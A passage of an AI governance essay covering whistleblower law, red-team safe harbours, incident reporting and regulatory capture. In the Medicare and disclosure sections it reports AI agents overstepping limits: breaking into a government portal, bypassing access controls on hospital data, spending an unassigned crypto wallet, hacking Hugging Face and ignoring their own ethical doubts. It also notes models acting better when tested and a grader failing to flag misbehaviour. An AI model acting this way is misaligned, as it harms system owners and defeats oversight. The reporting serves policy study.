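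Employees also have to guess what will happen to them if they raise objections. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and attributed it to sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders and most of her former colleagues can't tell which account is right, and some of those colleagues may decide that raising objections isn't worth the risk.

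Meta also faces claims that it used legal action against a whistleblower. Senator Josh Hawley questioned the company's chief executive about them in July 2026 (McKinnon, 2026, *Hawley Investigates Meta’s Treatment of Whistleblower Who Alleged China Ties*).

### What California changed in 2026

California has closed part of the gap for dangers that break no law. Its governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law applies to frontier developers, the companies that train models using the most computing power.

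The central provision, which CounselStack reproduces, bans any contract or policy that stops a "covered employee" from disclosing certain dangers, and bans retaliation against an employee who discloses them. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the state's rules for frontier AI, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The second ground is new because it doesn't require anyone to have broken the law.

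How much the law helps depends on its definitions. California's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee may report a breach of the law, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents may report a danger that doesn't break the law. It is unclear exactly who belongs to that group.

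The law also requires developers to let covered employees report concerns anonymously through an internal channel and to give them monthly updates on any investigation. Employers must also give staff written notice of their rights every year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The company's officers and directors receive summaries of the reports each quarter, though Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes an exception for any officer or director whom the report accuses.

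A hypothetical case shows the limits of this protection. A tester at a Californian developer finds that a new model behaves much better when it seems to recognise a test, so its published safety scores are too favourable. The tester is probably a covered employee, because the job involves assessing risk. But no law forbids a model from behaving this way. Unless the company knowingly misreported the scores, the tester would have to connect the finding to a foreseeable risk of 50 deaths or injuries to be protected, and a cautious lawyer might consider the link too weak.

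SB 53 was written to prevent disasters and does little to spread ordinary knowledge. Even if a tester is protected, the law covers reports outside the company only to the state's Attorney General and federal authorities. It gives the tester no right to tell a standards committee or the people drafting the EU code or writing the *International AI Safety Report*, who could turn one company's discovery into general guidance.

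The whistleblower protections also leave out some people with frontline knowledge. A bill analysis from the California State Assembly lists late amendments that removed contractors from the protections and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Data labellers often work for contractors, as do some of the testers who try to make models misbehave. The triage nurse with the sepsis alert isn't covered either, because a hospital isn't a frontier developer.

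Congress has passed nothing comparable. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still asking Congress to widen the proposals before it. A month later, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A whistleblower law might pass more easily, since Grassley's bill had sponsors from both parties, but a tester outside California can't rely on one passing.

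### Employees who speak anyway

AI company staff speak publicly more than this might suggest. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Lau and colleagues report that in September a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic with a warning about existential risk, and the resignation went viral.

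The open letter is good evidence that not all employees are too frightened to speak, but weak evidence that technical knowledge gets out. Its signatories state an opinion, while confidentiality agreements mainly restrict facts. An official who reads it learns that many insiders are worried, but not which test result worried them or how to reproduce the test. Signing with a thousand colleagues is also much safer than being the only tester to report a particular model.

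### Outsiders who test models

Researchers outside the companies have to accept terms of service, which usually forbid users from trying to get dangerous or abusive output from a model. Anyone testing the model's safeguards has to do this. The company's enforcement software may not be able to distinguish a tester from a criminal, so it suspends the account. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen while he was documenting how readily its image generator reproduced scenes from films. Researchers may also fear lawsuits under computer-misuse or copyright law.

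A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects people who test a system in good faith. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies offer two kinds. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws, and a technical safe harbour would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. To keep companies from choosing friendly testers, universities or other independent bodies could vouch for applicants, or companies could at least offer a transparent appeal.

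Researchers need both legal protection and continued access. A researcher who can't be sued still has no result if they lose access halfway through an experiment, and one with a working account may hesitate to publish if a lawsuit is possible.

In 2025, a larger group led by Longpre published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which covers what should happen after someone finds a flaw. It recommends a standard report form, disclosure programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs, and a shared centre to pass reports on. The centre matters because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on others, so telling only one developer leaves the rest exposed.

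Companies have adopted some of this. OpenAI already had a safe harbour for security research and extended it to academic work on model safety after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can choose to offer. These promises are still voluntary, so a company can withdraw or narrow them, and it initially decides what counts as good faith. Nobody knows how many studies researchers have abandoned because of the terms, since they rarely report abandoned studies.

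### Access without permission to use it

Companies also deliberately give academics access, and here the obstacle may be on the academics' side. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined 15 publicly documented schemes that offer researchers AI seats, credits or computing power, and found that ten met its criteria, including six from frontier AI companies. Lavinda had a language model code the documents in two separate passes, each without access to the other's answers.

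Lavinda expected to find many hidden requirements that only a university could satisfy, but found only three across all ten schemes. The documents usually explained who could apply but said little about what happens after the award. Six schemes didn't state how long access lasts. Between five and seven, depending on the coding pass, didn't state who is liable for its use. In eight or nine, the public terms didn't establish that a researcher could go ahead without further action by the university.

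She then followed her own award, a workspace with 25 seats for a scientific team. Her university's policy told staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI products, so she described the planned work, excluded confidential data, and asked whether it was allowed. The system generated a ticket, but eighteen days later she had received no substantive reply or request for documents, and nobody had told her who could decide. The company could count the seats as awarded even though her students had no clear permission to use them.

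This is one request at one university, observed for less than three weeks by the person who made it, and many universities would take longer than that to approve a routine contract. The figure of eight or nine schemes is also uncertain, because it combines real, possible and unclear obstacles, and the two coding passes agreed only slightly better than chance would predict. The awards were also for using AI in science, and a request to attack a model's safeguards would probably alarm a university more. Still, the case doesn't fit the view that companies withhold knowledge from academics who seek it, because the company made the offer and nobody at the university seemed to be responsible for deciding whether to accept it.

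### The Medicare breach as a timeline

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools) broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In November, a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach in parliament, leaving an unusually complete record of who knew what. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

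| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
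| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards of a public one, turned to the Medicare portal after failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Albanese objected to the delay and to the news arriving by email to a general mailbox.

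OpenAI could have been withholding the news for only part of the 92 days before the prime minister's office heard of the breach. For up to 54 of those days, the company apparently didn't know about the breach, which it found while reviewing billions of old evaluation and training runs. Secrecy or legal caution could account for the next 29 days, when OpenAI knew but hadn't told Australia, though checking the finding would also have taken some time. The last nine days passed inside the Australian government.

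Those nine days fit the view that the groups lack contact. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. PM&C found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks and that officials were unsure whether this incident was something new, so they were slow to consider what it meant for policy. PM&C also judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommended exploring secondments and staff exchanges with AI companies, which would make sense if the problem was that people didn't know whom to contact.

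Australia plans to create a safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

### What OpenAI now publishes, and what it missed

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a process for disclosing cases in which its models act against instructions or in ways their developers wouldn't have wanted. Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the company described its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Researchers and journalists had sometimes revealed incidents before the company did, including its agents' use of a German wiki page as a message board.

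By mid-October the list had grown to 19 incidents. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most happened in May or June, and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. In one, an agent got around the access controls on an unnamed government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In June, another agent spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it, which OpenAI discovered in September.

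The published cases contain detail that policymakers rarely get. In the hospital case, the agent's written reasoning contains several doubts about whether its actions were ethical, but it carried on. A second model, which OpenAI used to grade the agent's work, didn't consistently flag the behaviour, which is relevant to any rule that lets companies monitor AI with other AI.

But the scheme is voluntary, so OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and a reader can't tell whether the 19 are typical. A company that publishes its failures also looks worse than a competitor that publishes none, even if the competitor has had more.

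The list also weakens the idea that companies have a complete account of incidents and refuse to share it. OpenAI added four incidents in October, and it had learned of three of them only in August or September. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports a similar delay in July, when an agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People familiar with the investigation told iTnews that OpenAI noticed the attack only well after others had contained it. A promise to share everything would not have revealed incidents that nobody at the company yet knew about. OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation runs, which should shorten the delay.

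### How shared incident reporting works elsewhere

American aviation has run a reporting system for near misses since 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic who notices a hazard or makes a mistake sends a report to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA's analysts remove the names, look for patterns and send out alerts. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, has promised not to use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.

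The arrangement gets knowledge from frontline practitioners by withholding only the name of the person who reported. It also makes different bodies responsible for learning and for punishment.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) draws on public health and nuclear safety. International health rules require governments to pass on outbreak warnings within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency provides standard categories for nuclear incidents, so that regulators in other countries can understand a report. Mengesha thinks AI will be harder because its harms don't fit neatly into categories, there may be less time to respond, and the older systems had decades to build trust. Companies may also prefer to stay vague about their plans because it helps them bargain with regulators.

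California already requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The office will publish anonymised annual summaries of these reports from 2027.

The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified as a critical safety incident. The California Legislature's definition includes loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into a portal and hurts nobody doesn't obviously meet either test. Yet incidents like this are the ones worth collecting, because they show how a model fails while the failure still does little harm, and they are far more common than disasters.

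So a useful reporting system for AI would have to include near misses. It would also need a duty to look for them, since a 15-day deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident would not have prevented most of the Medicare delay. Reports would have to reach the owner of the affected system as well as a regulator. If the aim is to learn from everyone who deals with AI, a contractor or a nurse should be able to file a report, which a system built around duties on developers doesn't allow.

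The hardest choice is what protection to promise people who report incidents. PM&C recommended that Australia explore protections for companies and others that disclose incidents and near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The same review asked officials to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Each proposal makes sense alone, but a company that thinks a report could lead to prosecution will have its lawyers write the report, or will look less hard for incidents. Aviation reporting schemes manage this conflict by excluding crimes and accidents from the protection they offer. They also offer it to individual workers, who gain little by covering up for an airline. AI companies employ enough people for the same approach to be worth trying.

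### The case for secrecy

Some of what companies withhold would do damage if they published it. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described how its model had made a government server carry out instructions without a password. Anyone who read that before the agency had fixed the portal could have tried the same thing. Publishing detailed results from tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon would be worse, because an account of where the model succeeded is partly a guide to making one, and a software update can't remove that danger.

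Privacy is another good reason for secrecy. A tester who wants to show that a chatbot mishandled a suicidal user would need to reveal a conversation the user thought was private, and removing the user's name may not hide their identity.

The commercial argument for secrecy is more mixed. A company that pays for a better way of testing or training models loses some advantage if rivals can copy it, and may invest less next time. If the method makes models more capable, sharing it could also speed up a race that many people in the field want to slow. But the public would want rivals to copy a method for detecting dangerous behaviour. A company that labels everything a trade secret also protects itself from embarrassment, not only from competitors.

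Governments also withhold information. Australia at first published only the recommendations of its review, and Albanese suggested that it held back the rest for national security reasons. The tabled messages show that government staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready, which is a concern more about press coverage than security.

These arguments justify keeping particular facts from particular people, but not keeping the Medicare breach from Services Australia, which already owned the data and was the only body that could fix the portal. Security researchers have for years told the owner of a flawed system privately and published after the repair. Similarly, California has developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from models they use internally, and the office keeps the summaries confidential.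 Companies have also begun to let embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to that of staff, see confidential material and publish what remains after redaction.

Supporters of confidential channels tend to overlook how few people can use what is shared. The office that receives a summary may understand the risk well, but academics can't check the analysis, other developers can't learn from it, and whoever writes the next governance report can't cite it.

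## The view that unequal power decides whose knowledge counts

Confidential channels let a few well-placed people share what they know with each other. Critics who blame unequal power think much of AI policy works this way, including the parts formally open to everyone. On their account, the triage nurse's knowledge is left out because the hospital, the software vendor and the ministry can all finish their work without the nurse's agreement. They think introducing the nurse to an official or cancelling a confidentiality agreement wouldn't change that.

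### Why more contact can widen the gap

Officials who know little about AI have to ask people who know more. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which warns against hasty regulation, points out that the dominant technology companies supply much of this expertise and have a stake in how officials use it. These companies can also respond easily because they employ people to do it. Renjie Butalid complains in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics* (2025) about 30-day consultations in which civil society groups volunteer their time while industry sends policy teams with lobbying budgets.

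In 2023, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry, according to a lobbying watchdog's figure cited in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper also cites a count showing that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington that year.

More meetings with officials narrow the gap between industry and everyone else only if somebody changes who gets invited, or pays for the people who can't afford to come. Suppose officials hold 100 meetings with the Commission's split, so industry gets 77 and everyone else, including nurses, academics and charities, gets 23. If the officials double the number of meetings and choose guests as before, industry gets 154 and everyone else gets 46, which increases industry's lead from 54 meetings to 108.

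A meeting isn't the same as influence, of course. An official can hear ten lobbyists and believe none of them.

### What counts as regulatory capture

In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account of regulatory capture, established companies welcome strict regulation because it keeps out competitors. Later researchers added cases in which an industry gets rules that are too weak, or no rules at all.

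Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. The definition excludes good rules that companies persuade governments to adopt and bad rules that officials write without industry influence.

The definition of capture is clear, but applying it requires agreement on what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Someone who cares most about innovation will therefore find capture in different laws than someone who cares most about community control. Claims of capture can also become impossible to disprove, because critics can read a company's support for strict rules as an attempt to shut out rivals and its opposition as an attempt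 to avoid costs. An accusation of capture is of little use unless the accuser specifies the outcome and who it harms.

### What 17 interviews found

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, and ten people or groups from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee looked at a table of ways industry can influence policy and picked the ones that mattered most in AI.

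Agenda-setting came up most often, in 15 interviews. It means influencing which problems policymakers consider and how they think about them, often before anyone has drafted a rule. Interviewees described companies warning of losing a race with China, and publishing voluntary safety policies that then become the starting point for regulation. One former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue "in the technical weeds", where they know more than anyone else. This weakens the argument that governments mainly need more engineers, because engineers may correct a company's figures while still accepting its choice of subject.

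Lobbying, which Wei and colleagues call advocacy, came up in 13 interviews and included private meetings and dinners as well as formal events. Nine interviews covered control of information, in which a company releases flattering examples and withholds the rest. Interviewees also discussed officials taking jobs in industry and industry staff entering government. Two independently raised the case of Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act. Others thought this kind of hiring wasn't yet a major problem in AI. Some also mentioned industry money for technical posts in government, the practice behind the dispute over congressional fellows.

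The interviewees mostly feared weak regulation or none. Only three talked about companies using rules to hurt competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not believe that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

That last finding deserves more attention because the participants had every opportunity to blame the companies. The rest of the study records what informed observers suspected, and its counts show how often subjects came up, not how much they influenced any law. The sample wasn't random, and showing people a list of mechanisms probably encouraged them to find examples.

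In 2024, only four interviewees thought donations and gifts were an important channel of influence, though another expected them to become one. By 2025, AI companies were paying for political campaigns on both sides, and Anthropic was funding opponents of Leading the Future, a group that campaigns against strict AI rules. In 2024 it was also reasonable to say that "industry" wanted light regulation, but companies now disagree openly about how much they want.

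Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) take a harsher view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles about the AI Act negotiations and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common included claims that regulation stifles innovation, and disputed readings or violations of laws such as copyright and antitrust.

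The number is weaker evidence of capture than it looks. News articles about contentious events will report many disputes, and someone who argues that a rule would stifle innovation may be sincere or even right. Birhane and colleagues show how common these arguments and tactics are in the coverage. To show capture in Wei and colleagues' sense, they would also need to link the arguments and tactics to a rule that turned out worse for the public.

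### Industry money in universities

Academics are the obvious people to check what companies tell governments, so it matters who pays them. Ten of the interviews by Wei and colleagues covered industry's influence on universities.

Research on large models needs more computing power than most universities own, so academics borrow it from companies. One interviewee thought this favoured research that is useful to the company lending it. Companies can also look for academics who already agree with them and give them professorships, seats on advisory boards or time off teaching. Hardly any interviewees described bribery, but this support can shift the balance of published opinion without changing anyone's mind. An academic who thinks the company is wrong is still free to say so, but has fewer assistants and less time than those it supports.

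One AI ethics researcher recalled asking a circle of people at a conference who were very critical of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind. A large share had. Wei and colleagues use the story to show how widespread industry ties are, but it also shows that people can work for a company or take its money and still criticise it. Their criticism may even be better because they have seen the company from inside.

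Independent grants and publicly funded computing would help in either case, because university departments could run their own experiments without having to guess whether a sponsor would object to the results.

### What people send to US agencies

US agencies planning a rule usually have to publish a proposal, let anyone comment on it, and consider the comments. If companies dominate by overwhelming officials with technical material, it should be visible in this process.

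In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites.

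Companies do not seem to gain influence in this part of the process by supplying more evidence, but they may still have more influence than other groups. Tran and colleagues point out that industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress, and earlier research they review found that businesses influence final rules more than others do. If the same is true for AI, the groups that bring more evidence have less effect, which is close to what critics of unequal power argue. But nobody has yet traced these AI comments through to the final rules, and a company that describes its own unpublished tests may be giving officials valuable information without citing anything.

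The way Tran and colleagues built their sample may matter as much as their result. They started with 13,698 comments and removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, about four-fifths of which came from individuals. This was sensible for a study of citations, because earlier work had found little substance in very short comments. But it would also have removed a one-sentence comment from the nurse explaining why the sepsis alert goes wrong for asthma patients. An agency employee with thousands of comments to read probably takes similar shortcuts.

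### The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress

In October 2026, *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe, with the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's SB 53. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend one. Outside evaluators would check the companies' models, and the companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

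Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Hashim (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of letting the model go ahead.

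The draft would also have overridden some state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53. Under it, the Commerce Department could never have set its own standards for evaluators or for safe models. But Hashim thought some provisions improved on the FRONTIER Act, such as those on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft bill put the company's published policy ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices that wanted to see it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply and answers that people who circulate a bill are normally understood to be asking for what is in it. Cimino called the part on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

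In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he had never read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). In the same statement, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), he said that he had written several alternative structures for SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill of 2024, discussed them with its sponsor, drafted most of the company's letter proposing amendments, and phoned the governor. He also said that Anthropic had since pushed for laws stronger than SB 53 in five other states, and had played a key role in passing one in Illinois.

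The case is better evidence about who gets to influence a law early than about capture. Congressional offices asked an AI company for text before a proposal existed, and the public saw that text only because of a leak. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought this stage may be the most important, because it determines what the draft law will look like. The case doesn't meet Wei and colleagues' definition of capture, since the federal draft hasn't become law and the state laws Amodei describes would constrain his own company. Access didn't give Amodei control either, because the governor vetoed SB 1047 anyway.

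The leak also shows that outsiders have some power once they can read a document, as Anthropic made concessions within days. But the critics whom Stanciuc and Hashim quote all work on or write about AI policy, and the argument was about how to stop catastrophes. Nobody seems to have asked data labellers what they thought of the arrangements for outside evaluation, though labellers know a good deal about how companies run quality checks that the companies themselves pay for.

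### A US framework with unpublished terms

The US government also has power over AI companies, and has used it with little public explanation. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not require a licence. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

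By early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

The arrangement supports the wider complaint about power, because officials and a few developers are working out the rules between themselves and haven't published the terms. Academics therefore can't point out gaps in the terms, and hospitals that depend on these models can't tell the negotiators how a sudden withdrawal would affect patients. This is a problem even though a government that can force a company to withdraw its best products doesn't look captured by that company. There are good reasons to keep the details of tests for bioweapons or hacking secret, but those reasons don't obviously apply to how long the government may hold a model or what a company can do if it disagrees.

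### Labellers, nurses and poorer countries

Data labellers and content moderators are easy to ignore because they often work for a contractor, sometimes in another country. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said AI companies had claimed to have no information about working conditions at their data suppliers. If that is true, nobody at those companies can pass on what labellers know. Laws can exclude these workers too, as when California removed contractors from the whistleblower protections in SB 53.

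Nurses and care staff are in a different position because they use the product, and a sensible company wants to hear from its users. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) examines what companies want to hear about. The researchers first read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, such as the OECD and Amnesty International, to find out why developers are supposed to involve other people. According to these documents, participation should give affected people more say over decisions, reveal risks early and let the public monitor the system. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them.

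Companies involved outsiders mainly for commercial reasons, such as making a product more valuable to customers or complying with the law. Kallina and colleagues trace this to ordinary software development, where the usual methods call for working closely with paying customers and direct users. An earlier study they describe found that AI staff knew how to involve the wider public but rarely saw it happen at work, partly because of the time and money it takes. Their own survey is limited because most respondents came from a paid online panel that couldn't filter for AI workers, so the team relied on people's own descriptions of their experience.

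With the sepsis software, the hospital is the customer and the nurse is a user. The vendor has a commercial reason to ask the nurse whether the alert is easy to read, but less reason to ask whether the hospital should have bought it or whether hiring another nurse would have done more good. Patients are neither customers nor users, so a company following its normal methods may never speak to them.

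Companies also publish little about what AI does to workers. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Closing the workforce blind spot in corporate AI governance* (2026) found that 13% of 200 major technology companies mention effects on the workforce or employment when they write about AI, and one of the 200 mentions that AI might displace jobs. Companies may be studying the question without publishing anything. The alliance wants governments to extend existing reporting rules, such as those for workers affected by the move away from fossil fuels, instead of creating new ones.

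People outside rich countries face the problem at a larger scale. Tewari and Hickok report that speakers from India, Brazil and elsewhere at the February 2026 meeting on AI governance rejected the assumption that their countries could simply import safety rules from richer ones. For many of them, safety meant first of all preventing the harm AI is doing now through biased output, discrimination and misinformation, and they worried that a focus on extreme future risks would hide that harm. Some obstacles were more basic, since many regions lack data in local languages and standards for evaluating models, and many Pacific countries have no data protection framework.

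Inviting these countries is not enough, because they have few officials to send. When a Pacific government with a handful of technology officials sends one to a summit in Europe, that person is not at home writing the data protection law.

### Bargaining, deliberation and reports by practitioners

Union bargaining addresses unequal power more directly than consultation does, because the employer needs the workers' agreement. In 2023, after a strike of almost five months, the Writers Guild of America won a contract under which Hollywood studios can't require writers to use AI and must tell them when material they're given is AI-generated. The writers knew how studios were likely to use AI, and they turned that knowledge into binding rules without waiting for legislation.

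Few frontline practitioners have as much bargaining power as a studio's writers, who are hard to replace. An AI company can move a labelling contract to another supplier or another country. In May 2023, more than 150 workers who had moderated content or labelled data for companies including Facebook and OpenAI met in Nairobi and pledged to form a union, *Time* magazine reported. Even a strong union mostly bargains with one employer or industry. Nurses can use their contract to get the sepsis alert fixed in one group of hospitals, but it may stay unchanged everywhere else unless someone collects the contract terms and takes them to a regulator.

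California has tried asking the public about policy through its Engaged California programme, which began with the Los Angeles wildfires of 2025. Harvard's Ash Center, which published *How AI Fails Us*, describes it as the first state-run deliberation programme in the US. According to an opinion piece in the Miami Herald, more than 900 affected people logged on to a state website, made over 1,300 comments, compared 19 policy options and agreed on an action plan. The piece says the plan is now shaping decisions on burying power lines, fire-resistant building and faster permits. Weinberg (2025), in *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, also thought the pilot was promising.

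In 2026 the programme moved on to a statewide deliberation about how government should respond to the economic effects of AI. A bill, AB 2103, would make the programme permanent and place it in the state's Office of Data and Innovation. An analysis from the California Legislature quotes supporters who valued the programme's ability to continue from one administration to the next. The Ash Center reports that California has now written public deliberation into law.

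The wildfire plan is encouraging, but the claim that it changed decisions comes from an enthusiast, and the state might have buried power lines after a fire anyway. The 900 participants also chose to take part, so they may have had more time or stronger opinions than their neighbours. According to democracy.community's *You Can Enroll Now in Engaged California*, the law's drafters chose not to define exactly what counts as a deliberation, so that the programme could keep improving. A future governor who wanted less public input could use the same freedom to run a short online survey instead. The programme also consults people as California residents, so it is some help to a nurse who lives there but excludes labellers in Kenya.

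Practitioners can also write the governance report themselves. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published its *State of AI Ethics Report* since 2020. Volume 7, published in November 2025, brought together practitioners, researchers, advocates and communities from several continents, though its editors acknowledged that many voices were still missing. The plan for *State of AI Ethics Report Volume 8* (2026), which has been open to contributors since May, includes chapters on labour and health care. One proposed topic, how clinical staff can refuse harmful uses of AI, is much closer to the triage nurse's problem than anything in the *International AI Safety Report*.

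No law, standard or official code that used volume 7 has come to light. That doesn't prove it failed, since an official may have read it and started to see consultations differently without ever citing it. But officials had a reason to read the *International AI Safety Report* because governments were involved from the start, while nobody in government has to respond to a report that practitioners publish on their own. "Practitioner" is also a broad term here. The opening pieces of volume 7 come from a startup founder, a philosopher and a professor who used to lead responsible AI at a bank. They know things that academics often don't, but they don't do the labelling themselves.

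### Objections to the power explanation

Some of what policymakers need to know exists only inside companies. Only OpenAI could have found its agent's break-in to the Medicare portal by searching old training runs. Wei and colleagues themselves call some industry participation inevitable and desirable. A regulator who refused to meet companies for fear of capture would write more rules that depend on tools that don't exist, like the ones Reuel and colleagues found. This is a strong argument for listening to companies, but a much weaker one for letting them write the first draft or keeping the meetings secret.

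Participation can waste people's time if it doesn't affect decisions. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 academic software projects, most of which consulted outsiders without letting them influence the core aims. A nurse who gives up a day off for that kind of consultation would have been better off not taking part. Serious participation is slower, and Wei and colleagues accept that it could hold up policy in a field that changes within months. But working quickly favors groups that already have proposals drafted, because a congressional office that needs legal text by Friday will use what is available.

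The objection that worries me least in theory and most in practice concerns representatives.

 

A union's officers answer to its members, but not to patients or to workers who never joined, and a charity's policy director may never have worked labelling images. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI also threatens the economic interests of groups such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, any of which could try to sway a regulator.

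A nurses' union that opposes the sepsis alert might be right about the false alarms and also want to protect its members' jobs. A regulator can ask how often the alert goes off for asthma patients who have just used an inhaler, and check the answer against hospital records, without deciding which motive is stronger. It can do the same when the vendor says the alert works.

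## What does frontline knowledge add to a rule or a report?

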